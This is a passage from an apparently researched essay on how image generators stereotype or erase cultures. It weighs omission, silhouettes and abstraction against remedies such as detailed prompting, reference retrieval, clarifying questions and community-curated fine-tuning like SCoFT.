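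Critics of omission can appeal to the idea of symbolic annihilation, a term that the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross introduced in a 1976 study of television. They argued that appearing in a society's stories signals that a group exists and matters, so members of an absent group get the message that they don't count. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman soon applied the term to women, and included portrayals that condemn or trivialise them. By her broader definition, caricature is also symbolic annihilation, and psychologists similarly count stereotyped portrayals as a form of invisibility. The concept therefore supports an objection to empty scenes, but it doesn't justify putting the caricature back.

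One picture without people does little harm, since many ordinary pictures, such as those of kitchens, have no people in them. Omission does harm when it affects some groups more than others. If a publisher illustrated a geography textbook with generated images and left people out wherever the generator tends to caricature them, the chapters on France and Canada would show families at dinner, while the chapter on Papua New Guinea would show only houses and food. Leaving people out of every chapter would treat the countries equally but would be a strange choice for a textbook about how people live.

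In one small example from the journalists' test, whether ChatGPT drew people depended on the group. It illustrated the achievements of Black, Asian and Hispanic people with people making music, doing science and writing. For white people, it offered to symbolise their achievements and drew planets, books, cameras and paintbrushes around a large strand of DNA. This difference in treatment was hard to defend, but one such picture does little to reduce white people's visibility, because generators draw them almost everywhere else. A group that rarely appears would lose much more from the same treatment.

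Leaving people out also doesn't remove stereotypes from the scenery. Meta AI's picture of a grass-roofed hut for "an Aboriginal Australian's house" is a stereotype with or without people in it. An empty landscape can itself stereotype Indigenous peoples, as in Sora's New Zealand valley with almost no people. A designer who leaves people out of a picture of Indigenous land would have to keep the evidence that they live there, such as gardens, houses, roads and signs in their language.

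Some users leave people out themselves because they expect a bad result. A Pakistani filmmaker in the study by de Groote and Riccio wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure. He avoided the word "prophet" for fear of a caricature and asked instead for a lone figure on a dune, holding a camel's reins, with no visible face. One picture showed the camel's head in the person's hands. He thought religious viewers might take this as a reference to the battle of Karbala in 680, after which the victors carried away the severed head of Muhammad's grandson Husayn. Avoiding the word and the face didn't prevent an image that might accidentally offend.

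### The woman on the butter box

Land O'Lakes, a Minnesota dairy cooperative, chose between a disputed image and an empty landscape before designers faced that choice with image generators. It put a kneeling Native American woman on its packaging in 1928. In 1954 Patrick DesJarlait, an Ojibwe artist from Red Lake, Minnesota, redrew the woman, known as Mia, with a more detailed face and Ojibwe floral designs on her dress. In February 2020 the company unveiled packaging that kept a lake and trees but left Mia out. Its chief executive, Beth Ford, said the packaging should reflect the farmers who own the company, and didn't mention Mia.

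Several prominent Native women welcomed the change. Smithsonian magazine's *Land O’Lakes Drops the Iconic Logo of an Indigenous Woman* quotes Peggy Flanagan, then Minnesota's lieutenant governor and a member of the White Earth Band of Ojibwe, who thanked the company and wrote: "Native people are not mascots or logos. We are very much still here." Adrienne Keene, a Cherokee scholar at Brown University, was happy that children would grow up without seeing Mia in every grocery store, but she thought the company had missed a chance to admit publicly that the image was harmful.

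Walker, a Red Lake Anishinaabe journalist at Indian Country Today, followed the debate among Native people. Ruth Buffalo, a North Dakota state representative from the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, had linked the image to the sex trafficking of Native women and girls. A week later, Buffalo wrote that the press had reduced her view to a short quote, and urged people to make "real, contemporary Native American women visible".

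The artist's son, Robert DesJarlait, was glad at first that the image had gone. Then other Ojibwe people told him on Facebook how proud they had been as children to see a Native woman on a box of butter. He also noted that the two points of land in the lake behind Mia represented the Narrows at Red Lake, in an Ojibwe homeland. The Counter's *Land O’Lakes “Mia” was not a Native American stereotype* summarises an article in which he argued that every detail was intentional, and that removing Mia, an Ojibwe woman, left a landscape without identity or history.

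He didn't always defend the image so firmly. The Associated Press reported that he had mixed feelings and said the image had "certainly devolved into a stereotype". He told Twin Cities PBS that he had never seen Mia as a stereotype, but accepted that she might have become one as the public thought more critically about such images. These views are compatible if a stereotype depends on the viewers as well as the drawing. Most shoppers saw only a kneeling maiden with a box of butter, but an Ojibwe child could recognise the floral designs and the lake.

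The reactions of a few public figures can't establish what most Native Americans thought, but they show that members of the same people can disagree about whether the picture is a caricature. The argument for omission depends on that judgment. Flanagan and Buffalo both supported the removal, but neither presented an empty lake as a good way to represent Native people.

The case for removing Mia also applies only partly to image generators. A butter box doesn't need a person on it, and removing her didn't deny anyone a picture they had asked for. The closest equivalent is a generator that adds a feathered figure when the user asked only for a lake in Montana. Leaving that figure out follows the prompt, but leaving people out when the user asks for a Native American family does not.

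Paul Chaat Smith, a curator at the National Museum of the American Indian, told Smithsonian magazine that the removal ended the objectification of a Native woman, but that the company had replaced her with nothing. He wished for "an alternative besides stereotype or erasure". Land O'Lakes could have found one in 2020 by hiring an Ojibwe artist, as its advertising agency had done in the 1950s.

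## Silhouettes, faceless figures and other abstraction

A designer who wants to avoid stereotypes without leaving people out can draw them in less detail. This ranges from showing a family in flat colours to replacing them with simple pictograms. Less detail can remove some stereotypes from faces, but it often leaves those in clothes and props, because items such as a feathered headdress are easy to recognise in outline.

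### What each step removes

A photograph might show a Diné dentist treating a patient. She wears blue scrubs, a silver bracelet and a badge with the name Begay, a common Diné surname.

| Step | Removes | Keeps | What remains of the dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Little that the camera could see | Skin, face, expression, cloth, room | All of the above |
| Flat drawing | Texture, shading, freckles, wrinkles | Simplified features, colours and clothes | The same woman with smoother skin |
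| Faceless figure | Eyes, nose, mouth, expression | Skin colour, hair, clothes | A woman in scrubs whose mood nobody can tell |
| Silhouette | Everything inside the outline | Contours of hair and clothes, posture, tools | A dark shape leaning over a chair |
| Pictogram (a standard sign) | The individual contour | The fact that it's a person, sometimes the activity | A stock figure beside a stock chair |

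By the silhouette stage, viewers can still tell that she is a dentist, but nothing suggests that she is Diné. If the picture is supposed to show that, the designer has to add something that viewers can recognize in outline.

A rough calculation shows why the addition is likely to be a stereotype. Each visible cue multiplies the viewer's odds that the person belongs to a group:

odds after the cues = odds before × ratio for cue 1 × ratio for cue 2 × …

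The ratio for a cue is how much more often the viewer expects to see it on members of the group than on other people. Suppose a viewer expects one dentist in 100 to be Native American, which is odds of 1:99. With invented ratios of 4 for her face, 5 for the bracelet and 50 for the surname, the photograph raises the odds to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. This calculation assumes that the cues are independent. Silhouetting removes all three cues, and the odds fall back to 1:99. Scrubs and tied-back hair have a ratio of about 1, since dentists of every background have them. A war bonnet might have a ratio of 1,000, which alone would bring the probability back to 91%.

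The war bonnet belongs to Plains nations, not the Diné. Dentists also don't wear one at work, so the designer would probably change the activity too and end up with a figure on a ridge with a spear or a horse. The designer would then have used abstraction to remove the accurate cues while keeping the war bonnet.

The American artist Kara Walker relies on this property of outlines in much of her work. Her cut-paper silhouettes of the slave-owning South exaggerate lips, hair and posture, and viewers recognise the racist types at once although every figure is the same flat black. Walker has remarked that silhouettes and stereotypes both convey a lot with very little information.

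A generator is likely to produce the same shortcut even if nobody chooses it. Guidance favours images that match the prompt unusually well, and among silhouettes captioned "Native American", those are probably the ones with feathers. Stable Diffusion produced feathered headgear even when the prompt asked for caps, so adding "in silhouette" is unlikely to remove the feathers.

If a Diné dentist is shown in silhouette, the room could still be drawn in detail, with a legible poster in the Diné language on the clinic wall. Or a caption could give the dentist's name and say that they are Diné, so the outline wouldn't need to show it.

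### Flat drawings and toy figures

Computer scientists were turning photographs into drawings decades before text-to-image generators appeared, and they have tested whether this changes how viewers perceive the sitters. *NPRportrait 1.0* (Rosin, Lai and colleagues, 2020) used 60 portraits in three sets of 20, ranging from plain frontal faces in soft light to faces with strong shadows, odd expressions, or hats or hands in the way. The researchers ran 11 stylisation programs on each portrait, producing 660 pictures. Each of 225 people then judged the sitter's gender, age, attractiveness and ethnicity in 30 of these pictures. Another 56 people had judged the original photographs.

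The ethnicity score compares how viewers divided their answers between white, Black, South Asian, East Asian and other for the photograph and for the stylised version. The scores appear to be totals over the 20 portraits in a set. If so, the maximum is 40, which would mean that viewers of the photographs and viewers of the stylised versions never gave the same answer about the same portrait.

| Style | What the program draws | Error, easiest set | Error, hardest set |
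|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting | Soft, blended colours | 4.74 | 7.58 |
| Watercolour | Simplified areas of colour | 5.77 | 5.66 |
| Engraving | Black and white hatching | 6.37 | 7.88 |
| Puppet | Flat colours, lines and shaded skin | 10.83 | 17.81 |
| Julian Opie | A flatter version of the puppet style, after the British artist | 15.82 | 16.79 |
| Artistic sketch | Line drawing that distorts the face as a chosen artist would | 18.14 | 18.75 |

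The engraving style removes skin colour completely, yet it scored almost as well as the oil painting. Viewers could apparently identify ethnicity mostly from the shape and shading of the features. The styles that simplified or distorted the features did much worse. A designer who removes skin colour therefore doesn't remove ethnicity, and drawing a face as a cartoon can change the ethnicity viewers see.

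The most striking errors came from the puppet style. In the hardest set, viewers of the photographs had clearly classed five sitters as white, but between 44% and 88% of viewers of the puppet versions classed them as Black. Rosin and colleagues blame the lighting, since the program turned dim light in the photograph into dark shading on the skin. Abstraction therefore wasn't the cause in these five cases. It did cause errors in the Opie style, which the researchers found unsurprising given how little of the face remains.

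Each stylised picture had about ten viewers (225 × 30 / 660), so a figure such as 88% may mean seven people out of eight. With so few viewers, part of every score in the table is chance disagreement. The "correct" ethnicity is what most strangers guessed from the photograph, not the sitter's own answer. For one portrait in the easiest set, 37 of the 56 viewers chose Black and 15 chose South Asian. Viewers would have had to put a Diné or Māori sitter under "other" or one of the four remaining labels.

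Stylisation changed more than ethnicity. The Opie style made people look more masculine and somewhat younger. The watercolour style removed one sitter's freckles, which were too small for it to preserve, and the portrait's attractiveness score rose from −0.385 to 0.800 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many of the raters were East Asian, and Rosin and colleagues explain that some Asian cultures consider freckles unsightly. Another group of viewers might have preferred the portrait with them.

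These programs can only lose or distort what is in a photograph, while image generators can also add things. *Training-Free Stylized Abstraction* (Rahman, Narayan and Patel, 2025) describes a system that turns a photograph of a person into a LEGO figure, a knitted doll or a *South Park* character. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) describes the person's face, clothes, posture and surroundings, then condenses this description into a prompt for the image model Flux. It compares the resulting image with the photograph and corrects anything missing or wrong in the next prompt. It then translates the description into the chosen style, so that hair becomes yarn and eyes become buttons, and a last stage restores some of the photograph's structure.

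Rahman and colleagues report as a limitation that the system consistently associated "South Asian" with bindis or traditional jewellery, and "Middle Eastern" with facial hair, whether or not the person in the photograph had them, but they give no rate. The test set had only 10 photographs of ordinary individuals, 14 of groups and 30 of celebrities. The scores measured whether the person was recognisable and the style convincing, and neither was designed to detect stereotypes.

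The bindi probably appears because the photograph is first turned into a written description. If the description of a particular woman includes "South Asian", the image model supplies what it has learned to associate with the phrase. The goal of stylised abstraction adds to the problem. Rahman and colleagues define it as keeping a subject's most iconic traits, sometimes exaggerated, and dropping the fine detail. Their example is Einstein, who is recognisable as a knitted doll by his hair and moustache. An unknown woman from Chennai has no iconic traits of her own that a model could have learned, so the nearest available ones are those of her group.

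Many people now do this when they ask a chatbot to turn a family photograph into a cartoon. They can easily check the cartoon against the original for anything the chatbot added.

### Blank faces and outlines

A faceless or colourless figure is supposed to stand for anybody. The best-known example is the yellow emoji, which is meant to have no ethnicity. *Black or White but never neutral* (2021) tested how people interpret it by asking 488 readers to judge who had written social media posts. Both Black and white readers associated a yellow emoji with a white author, and white readers did so more strongly.

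The readers were judging the author of a text, not a person in a picture, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a grey figure in a textbook. It does fit what generators do when a prompt names no group. Viewers and generators both fill in a default, and for many viewers that default is a white person. If a designer blanks the face of an Indigenous cook to avoid a caricature, most readers may therefore take the cook to be white.

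Viewers can read more from silhouettes than designers intend. Davidenko (2007), in *Silhouetted face profiles*, converted 48 profile photographs into solid black shapes. He cropped each one at the forehead, below the chin and along the ear, so that no hair, clothing or head shape remained. Stanford undergraduates still identified the sitter's gender correctly 69.5% of the time. Their age estimates also correlated fairly well with the real ages (0.66, where 1 is perfect).

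Students correctly identified the gender of 83.3% of the men but only 55.7% of the women, little better than chance. Davidenko suggests that a shape without hair looks bald, and so male. He also notes that men's profiles vary more, so a woman's profile is more likely to fall where the two overlap. This is a second way for a default to return after abstraction, since viewers may see a row of "neutral" figures as men. The Opie style's masculine faces also suggest this.

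Davidenko cites a preliminary study he did with Michael Ramscar, in which people identified race from such profiles substantially more accurately than gender. Live Science's *Humans Can See Race and Sex Even in Simple Outlines* puts the accuracy for race at 85%. Geometric measurements also showed larger differences between the profiles of Black, white and Asian sitters than between those of men and women. So a black profile on a white page doesn't conceal a person's race, even without a hat, hair or clothes. These profiles were large and clean, though, and a small figure on a distant hillside would convey far less.

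Three broad racial categories are also very different from cultures, and nobody has suggested that a profile could distinguish a Diné woman from a Lakota or Quechua one. Together, the studies suggest that a silhouette can keep enough detail for viewers to sort people into broad racial categories, but loses the bracelet, badge and face that might have helped them recognise a particular person.

### Rows of identical figures

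The last step in abstraction is the pictogram, which is common in charts. Researchers use the term "anthropographics" for data graphics that show people as human shapes. A newspaper might print 100 small figures and colour 12 of them so that readers picture 12 per cent as people.

Dhawka, He and Willett (2023), in *We are the Data*, object that faceless figures make different peoples interchangeable. One experiment used the same three shapes, a man, a woman and a child, for migrants from the Middle East and from Southeast Asia, although the two groups had died in different places and of different causes. They also discuss a *New York Times* graphic that used similar figures for everyone who had died of COVID-19. It probably conveyed shared loss, but it hid the differences in race and class that had affected who caught the disease.

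They spent about four months trying to draw something better, using 100 imaginary people sampled at random from US census figures. When they coloured the figures in random shades of blue that had no meaning, they suspected that many viewers would still interpret the lighter and darker blues as lighter and darker skin. When they used realistic skin tones, they had to decide which tones to give to people whom the census calls Black or white. A narrow range for each group looked plausible but repeated an old habit of sorting people by colour. Choosing tones at random avoided that, but viewers might stop believing the chart. Hand-drawn heads could also show hairstyles, which created more chances to be accurate or offensive.

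Their sample also contained no Native Hawaiians, because a group that small rarely turns up in 100 random people. Drawing people in more detail can't help a group that isn't in the picture. The Bangladeshi woman from an Indigenous community had the same difficulty with 50 generated portraits, but here the designer has full control over the image.

Dhawka and colleagues didn't test how viewers react to their designs. Others have tested whether human shapes of any kind make viewers care more than ordinary charts do, usually by asking people to divide money between causes, and have found almost no effect. Built In's *Human-Looking Data Visualizations Don't Boost Empathy* quotes an author of a 2017 study of human-rights data as concluding that human-shaped graphics were "neither truly beneficial, nor detrimental". For *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?* (2021), Morais, Jansen and colleagues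 ran two large experiments that combined several design strategies to maximize the chance of detecting an effect. Compared with a simple bar chart, a graphic rich in information about the people had at best a small effect on how participants allocated hypothetical money.

Human shapes may affect viewers slightly more when viewers recognise their own group in them. Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2025), in *Seeing Identity in Data*, showed 720 Americans a graphic with one human icon for every victim of US mass public shootings from 2013 to 2023. Each participant saw a version that highlighted the white, Black or Hispanic victims, and for half of them this was their own group. Participants felt worse afterwards, and those who saw their own group highlighted felt slightly worse than the rest. The match accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in how much people's mood changed. An earlier study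 with bar charts found no such difference, but it had fewer participants, so the icons may not explain the different results.

Their graphic identified the group through highlighting and labels, without a headdress or skin tone. This is some support for naming a group in the caption and leaving such markers off the figure.

Even if human shapes add little, photographs of individuals might add something that abstraction removes. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, made three videos of about five and a half minutes on drought and hunger in Somalia, using material from the UN's humanitarian office. One told the stories of individual Somalis over their photographs, one explained charts, and one was half and half. The 460 participants could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. The average donation was $1.02 after the photographs and stories, $0.86 after the charts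 and $0.75 after the mixture. Only the difference between the photographs and the mixture was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that charts raise less money than photographs. None of the videos included silhouettes.

Older research that Lee-Robbins and Adar summarise is more relevant to anonymity. People tend to give most to one identifiable person, and in one experiment they gave less when the appeal added a second child. A row of identical figures shows nobody identifiable. But a single silhouette with a first name and a story might keep much of the effect, since readers would still know the appeal was about a particular person.

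Donations are a poor guide to fairness, because an appeal can raise a lot of money with a picture that the people in it would hate.

The advice on silhouettes in generated pictures of cultures rests on indirect evidence from filtered portraits, cropped profiles, emoji and charts. A direct test would ask one generator to show the same everyday scenes as photographs, flat drawings, faceless figures and silhouettes. Members of the depicted culture would say which pictures they recognised themselves in and which demeaned them, and outsiders would say what they had learned about that culture. Researchers could also easily count the silhouettes with a feather, spear or robe that the prompt didn't mention.

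### Hiding a real person

Photographers and aid organisations have practical reasons to hide a face that have nothing to do with stereotypes. Showing a refugee's face may endanger relatives in the country she fled, and showing a patient's face may reveal to his neighbours that he has HIV. UNICEF's guidelines require journalists to change the name and obscure the visual identity of children in certain cases, including those who have suffered sexual abuse or are living with HIV. Consent is harder to judge when the subject depends on the organisation taking the picture, and a person who agrees to appear in a clinic's leaflet has not necessarily agreed to appear on a poster in another country.

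The same guidelines note that hiding children isn't always in their interest. A child who has started a campaign or wants to be heard may lose something by appearing as a silhouette. A silhouette removes a person's individuality, and for some people the purpose of the picture is to be seen and named. If the person can be asked, their answer settles whether to show them.

Silhouettes can also reveal who someone is. In another of Davidenko's experiments, people matched cropped profiles to front-view photographs of the same faces with what he calls remarkable accuracy. A neighbour or police officer who already has someone in mind could recognise that person from a traced profile, perhaps one that still shows the outline of their hair and coat. A back view, a pair of hands or an invented drawing is safer. Uploading a photograph to a chatbot to have it turned into a drawing also gives the photograph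 to a company.

None of this is a reason to abstract a Māori family that a generator draws from a written prompt, because there are no real people to protect. Calling the blank faces respectful relies on a justification from photography that doesn't apply. Aid organisations have instead concluded that because generated people need no protection, they may show them in full photographic detail.

In 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch used AI-generated pictures in posts about police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests, saying it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals. Critics noticed that the stripes on a Colombian flag were in the wrong order and that the police uniforms were out of date, and Amnesty withdrew the pictures. The concern for safety was reasonable, but there are many real photographs of those protests, and a human-rights group depends on readers believing that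 its evidence is real. A drawing with faceless figures would have protected the protesters equally well without being mistaken for evidence.

Alenichev, who had led the study of Midjourney's captions for human zoos, collected more than 100 AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty that individuals and aid organisations had used in social media campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. In 2025 he told The Guardian that they reproduced the visual grammar of poverty, with children holding empty plates on cracked earth. Critics of aid advertising have long called such photographs "poverty porn", meaning that they exploit suffering to raise money. Generated images also appeal to organisations with small budgets because they are cheap and require no consent.

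Plan International, a children's charity, had used AI-generated pictures in a 2023 campaign against child marriage. It defended them as a way to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls, and said it had since adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children. Generated pictures do protect individual girls, so consent forms aren't needed for that purpose. But a consent form also gives a girl the chance to refuse a portrayal. When the girl is generated, nobody has that chance, and the picture still conveys something about girls from the country it depicts.

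Abstraction would have kept the pictures from looking like photographs, but the empty plate and the cracked earth would have conveyed the same stereotypes even in outline.

### The past, the sacred and the dead

Some reasons to abstract people do apply when a generator has invented them. One is that nobody knows what the people looked like. Dhawka and colleagues mention an immersive display about victims of US mass shootings that showed each person's age and gender but not their appearance, because its makers had no data on it. Illustrators of the distant past often have the same problem. Archaeologists may know the plan of a house and the contents of a cooking pit, but not the colour of a cloak or how people wore their hair. If an illustrator draws the house sharply and the figures vaguely, viewers can see which parts rest on evidence, whereas a photorealistic generated scene makes every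 part look equally certain.

Sora depicted "New Zealand in the 1700s" as an empty valley. It left out food gardens and fortified settlements, which are well documented and could be drawn in detail. Faces are harder, because many Māori of the time wore moko, tattoos whose designs relate to a person's ancestry and standing, so a generator that invents a moko also invents a lineage. Drawing a gardener without a face avoids that problem, but it also omits something the sources do record, since Sydney Parkinson, the artist on James Cook's first voyage, drew Māori with moko in 1769. Leaving a detail vague is honest only where the evidence is missing, so an illustrator has to check the sources first.

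Religious limits on images are another reason to abstract or omit people. Many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad. Others have painted him, and the artists of the *Siyer-i Nebi*, a life of the Prophet made for an Ottoman sultan in the 1590s, covered his face with a white veil. The Pakistani filmmaker who prompted for a lone figure with no visible face used an old solution, but those who object to any picture of Muhammad may also object to a veiled figure. The film *The Message* (1976) goes further and tells the story of his life without showing him at all. The choice between abstraction and omission depends on the audience's beliefs, which an image model can't infer from a prompt.

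The third case is mourning. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities avoid showing images of people who have died, or using their names or voices. The restriction may last for a period of mourning or much longer, and customs differ between communities and families. Australian broadcasters, museums and libraries commonly put a warning before such material, and the usual protocol is to ask the family before using it.

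A silhouette traced from a photograph is still a picture of that person, and relatives would be the most likely to recognise it, so darkening the figure doesn't remove the need to ask permission. Permission is harder to settle for generated pictures, because a face produced from millions of photographs may resemble someone in them without anyone knowing. That worry was one of Leaver and Srdarov's reasons for not publishing the images of families that their prompts returned. Turning those families into silhouettes would have hidden any resemblance in the faces, but the researchers still wouldn't have known whether the people in the training photographs, or their descendants, accepted this use of them.

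### Who chooses the abstraction

Some peoples leave out facial features in their own art. The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) of north-eastern North America traditionally leave the faces of their cornhusk dolls blank. In a well-known story, the Creator took the doll's face away because she was so proud of her beauty. The Aboriginal peoples of the Kimberley who are custodians of the Wandjina paint these spirits with large eyes and no mouth. An image generator that added the missing features would depict either figure incorrectly.

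These examples don't justify outsiders leaving out faces in general. The doll's blank face has meaning because Haudenosaunee people know the story behind it. When a publisher leaves an Indigenous family's faces blank, readers have no way to know that it did so because its image generator can't draw them well.

The difference is clearest when only some groups are drawn abstractly. In August 2025 ChatGPT drew an Australian's house as a realistic photograph and an Aboriginal Australian's house as a cartoon, though neither user nor designer had asked for that. A textbook would do the same thing deliberately if it showed a French family with faces and a Papua New Guinean family as shadows against a sunset, and pupils would learn to imagine meeting only the French family. The simplest safeguard is to use one style for the whole book. If the French family are silhouettes too, the style doesn't single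 out either family, and an editor who finds silhouettes dull will see that the problem affects every group.

Even when everyone is drawn in the same style, a particular people may not want to appear that way. Dhawka and colleagues warn that their own designs may not match how people from under-represented groups would choose to show themselves, and they name involving those people as the next step. In a commission for a clinic on the Navajo Nation, this could mean talking with the dentist, who may prefer a photograph.

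## Specific depiction through better data and community control

If the dentist on the Navajo Nation wants her face, badge and bracelet shown, the clinic can photograph her. An image generator has no record of her, so it needs those details from another source. The user can type them, the system can search for them or ask the user, or developers can train the model further on pictures that Diné people have chosen. These methods differ mainly in who decides what an accurate picture looks like.

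### Naming a people, place and period

A user might write a specific prompt, such as "a Diné dentist in blue scrubs treating a patient at a clinic in Window Rock, Arizona, in 2026". Naming the Diné excludes a generic "Native American", the place specifies the landscape, and the year counters the model's tendency to depict the past. Prompting doesn't change the model, so it can only bring out what the model has already learned.

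*Where Culture Fades* (2025) found that image generators can produce more cultural detail than they do by default. Phrases such as "Italian architecture" or "a person in traditional Chinese clothing" reliably produced details that plainer prompts left out. But these features are the easiest for a model to produce, and someone who asks for a Chinese person in a fleece jacket wants an image without them.

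*IMPLICIT-Bench* measured how often such requests succeed. Across all the benchmark's scenes, Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of requests for the stereotype and 48.1% of requests for the opposite. When the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every picture they sampled.

A detailed prompt usually needs several of these corrections at once. If each succeeded 48.1% of the time, independently of the others, a prompt for jeans, a gas stove and a city flat would get all three in 11% of pictures (0.481³). The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers chose scenes where Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype, and because a model that has drawn a city flat is more likely to include a gas stove.

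Detailed prompting also makes the most work for the people the generator depicts worst. A British user can type "a person cooking" and get someone in a kitchen, while a Māori user may have to specify the clothes, the stove and the decade, check the result and try again. Ghosh and colleagues recommend specific prompts to people who can't avoid these tools, but they acknowledge that this burden is unfair. Users from outside a culture may not know which details to ask for, so Ghosh and colleagues advise them to read about the culture or talk to its members first.

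### Looking things up before drawing

A system that searches the web could supply some of those details itself, and ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search in its thinking mode. OpenAI calls the result "well-researched", but its system card includes no test of whether searching makes a picture of a Diné clinic more accurate.

In *SAVIER*, Thai, Khong and Le (2026) tested how looking things up affects the output of openly released generators. They wrote 50 prompts, each about one Vietnamese subject, such as the *áo dài* (a long tunic), a phin coffee filter or a brick tower built by the Cham, a minority people in Vietnam. For each subject, a language model drafted a checklist of visible features from Wikipedia, and a person corrected it. A vision model then scored each picture from 0 to 100 against the checklist.

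| What the generator received | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| The prompt plus a looked-up description | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| The same, plus reference photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| The same, plus corrections after inspecting a first picture | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The descriptions came from *Culture-TRIP* (2025), a method that adds facts about an object to the prompt, such as the shape of a *hangari*, a Korean storage jar. They improved FLUX's results a good deal and Stable Diffusion XL's very little, while photographs improved both. The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

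This matters for commercial systems because some may search only for text, not reference pictures. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro did this.

Looking things up also made some pictures worse. The full system scored lower than the descriptions alone on eight of the 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL and on ten with FLUX. The Cham tower's score rose from 66.7 to 100 with Stable Diffusion XL but fell from 66.7 to 33.3 with FLUX. Thai and colleagues made only one picture per prompt for each configuration and left human judgments of the repaired pictures to future work.

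Generators score well on the checklist by drawing a named object correctly, which is only part of the problem. Searching for *áo dài* can help a generator draw the tunic better, but the results don't show how seldom a Vietnamese accountant wears one to the office. To reflect that, the system would need pictures of ordinary working days. Image searches for "Native American" have returned mostly historical pictures, so a careless search could lead the model to add a costume it would otherwise have left out.

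Even the strongest agents have difficulty finding the right picture. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on 500 prompts about subjects from the news of July 2026, including cultural ones. The best agent built on a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference picture for 51.5% of the prompts. The test is deliberately hard, because it includes only subjects for which at least half of the image results showed something else.

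A small people's dress may cause similar trouble, since a search could return photographs of neighbouring peoples. Li and colleagues trained a smaller agent to establish the facts from text first, then check each candidate photograph against its source and crop out everything but the subject. The agent found a correct picture for 67.2% of the prompts. For a culture, the equivalent first step would be to find out who a photograph shows, and when and on what occasion it was taken.

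### Asking the user or offering a choice

A generator could also ask the user questions before drawing. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind prototype that does this. Given a prompt, a language model lists the things likely to appear in the picture, with a probability and an importance score for each. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might give a 9% probability to American food and 35% to a fork. It then asks about something both uncertain and important, such as the cuisine, rather than the type of wood. The user can pick one of a few suggested answers or type another.

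Hahn and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who had a particular picture in mind and answered the agent's questions. Within five rounds, the agent's pictures scored at least twice as high for matching the target as pictures made without questions. In a separate study, people preferred the agent's pictures in more than 80% of 550 cases. These results show that questions help users get the picture they want, but questions would also help a user who wants a stereotyped picture, such as one with every Mexican in a sombrero.

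The wording of the question also matters. Ghosh and colleagues suggest telling users that generators often associate Mexicans with sombreros and asking whether they want to see any. This warns users about the stereotype, but it also suggests sombreros to people who may not have been thinking of them. Asking "Where in Mexico, and what is the person doing?" would give the generator more detail. Neither kind of question helps a user who doesn't know the answer, such as a teacher in Leeds who needs a picture of a Diné family and has never met one.

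Ghosh and colleagues also recommend offering several different pictures instead of only the most probable one. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make several pictures from one prompt in its thinking mode, but OpenAI's system card includes no measure of how much they differ. Pictures of Māori cooks in a flat, at a barbecue and in the kitchen of a *marae* (a communal meeting place) would show the user that there is a choice to make, whereas four cooks in different cloaks would not. If users still picked the most familiar picture each time, the pictures they publish would be as uniform as before.

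### Training on pictures chosen by people from the country

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new pictures. It could spare users from writing long prompts, because it changes what the model draws when a prompt gives few details. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic AI system, gives this as one reason for fine-tuning its image model on a curated set of Qatari, Arab and Islamic pictures.

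*SCoFT* (Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning), by Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), is the best-documented attempt to let members of a culture choose the pictures. For each country, the researchers recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person contributed 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own photographs or ones they had found through Google. The pictures cover nine subjects, including food, clothing, cities and festivals, with both traditional and modern examples.

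The resulting dataset, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), has 924 pictures: 189 from China, 162 from Korea, 151 from the United States, 148 from India, 140 from Nigeria and 134 from Mexico.

With so few pictures, ordinary fine-tuning tends to make the model copy them. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that discourages copying. They also used the mistakes of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, as bad examples. For each chosen photograph, the original model drew its own version of the scene with the same layout, so that the two differed mainly in cultural detail. Training then moved new pictures towards the photograph and away from the bad example by reducing this quantity:

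loss = max(d₁ − λ × d₂ + m, 0)

Here d₁ is the distance from the new picture to the chosen photograph, d₂ is its distance to the original model's version (the bad example), λ is the weight given to the bad example, and m is a safety margin. A neural network measures these distances, based more on what the pictures contain than on their exact pixels. If λ is 1 and m is 0.2, a new picture at a distance of 0.5 from the photograph and 0.4 from the bad example has a loss of 0.3. If training changes the distances to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is 0 and this rule no longer changes the model.

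To test the method, 51 people with experience of China, Korea, India, Mexico or Nigeria ranked four pictures for each prompt from 1 (best) to 4. One picture came from the original model and three from fine-tuned versions. Random ranking would give every model an average of 2.5.

| Ranked by | Original Stable Diffusion | Simplest fine-tuned version | Full SCoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best representation of the culture | 3.07 | 2.56 | 1.84 |
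| Least stereotypical | 2.98 | 2.66 | 1.91 |
| Least offensive | 3.07 | 2.59 | 1.78 |

The overall order was the same for every country except India, where the two best versions swapped places. By contrast, the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.813 for the original model to 0.799 for full SCoFT. Liu and colleagues conclude that this score is unsuitable for judging cultural accuracy.

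Rankings show which of four pictures people find least offensive, but even that picture may offend them. The dataset also treats each country as one culture. It has only 148 pictures for India, so whether an Adivasi village or a Dalit household appears depends largely on the contributors' backgrounds.

### A successor that drops the contributors

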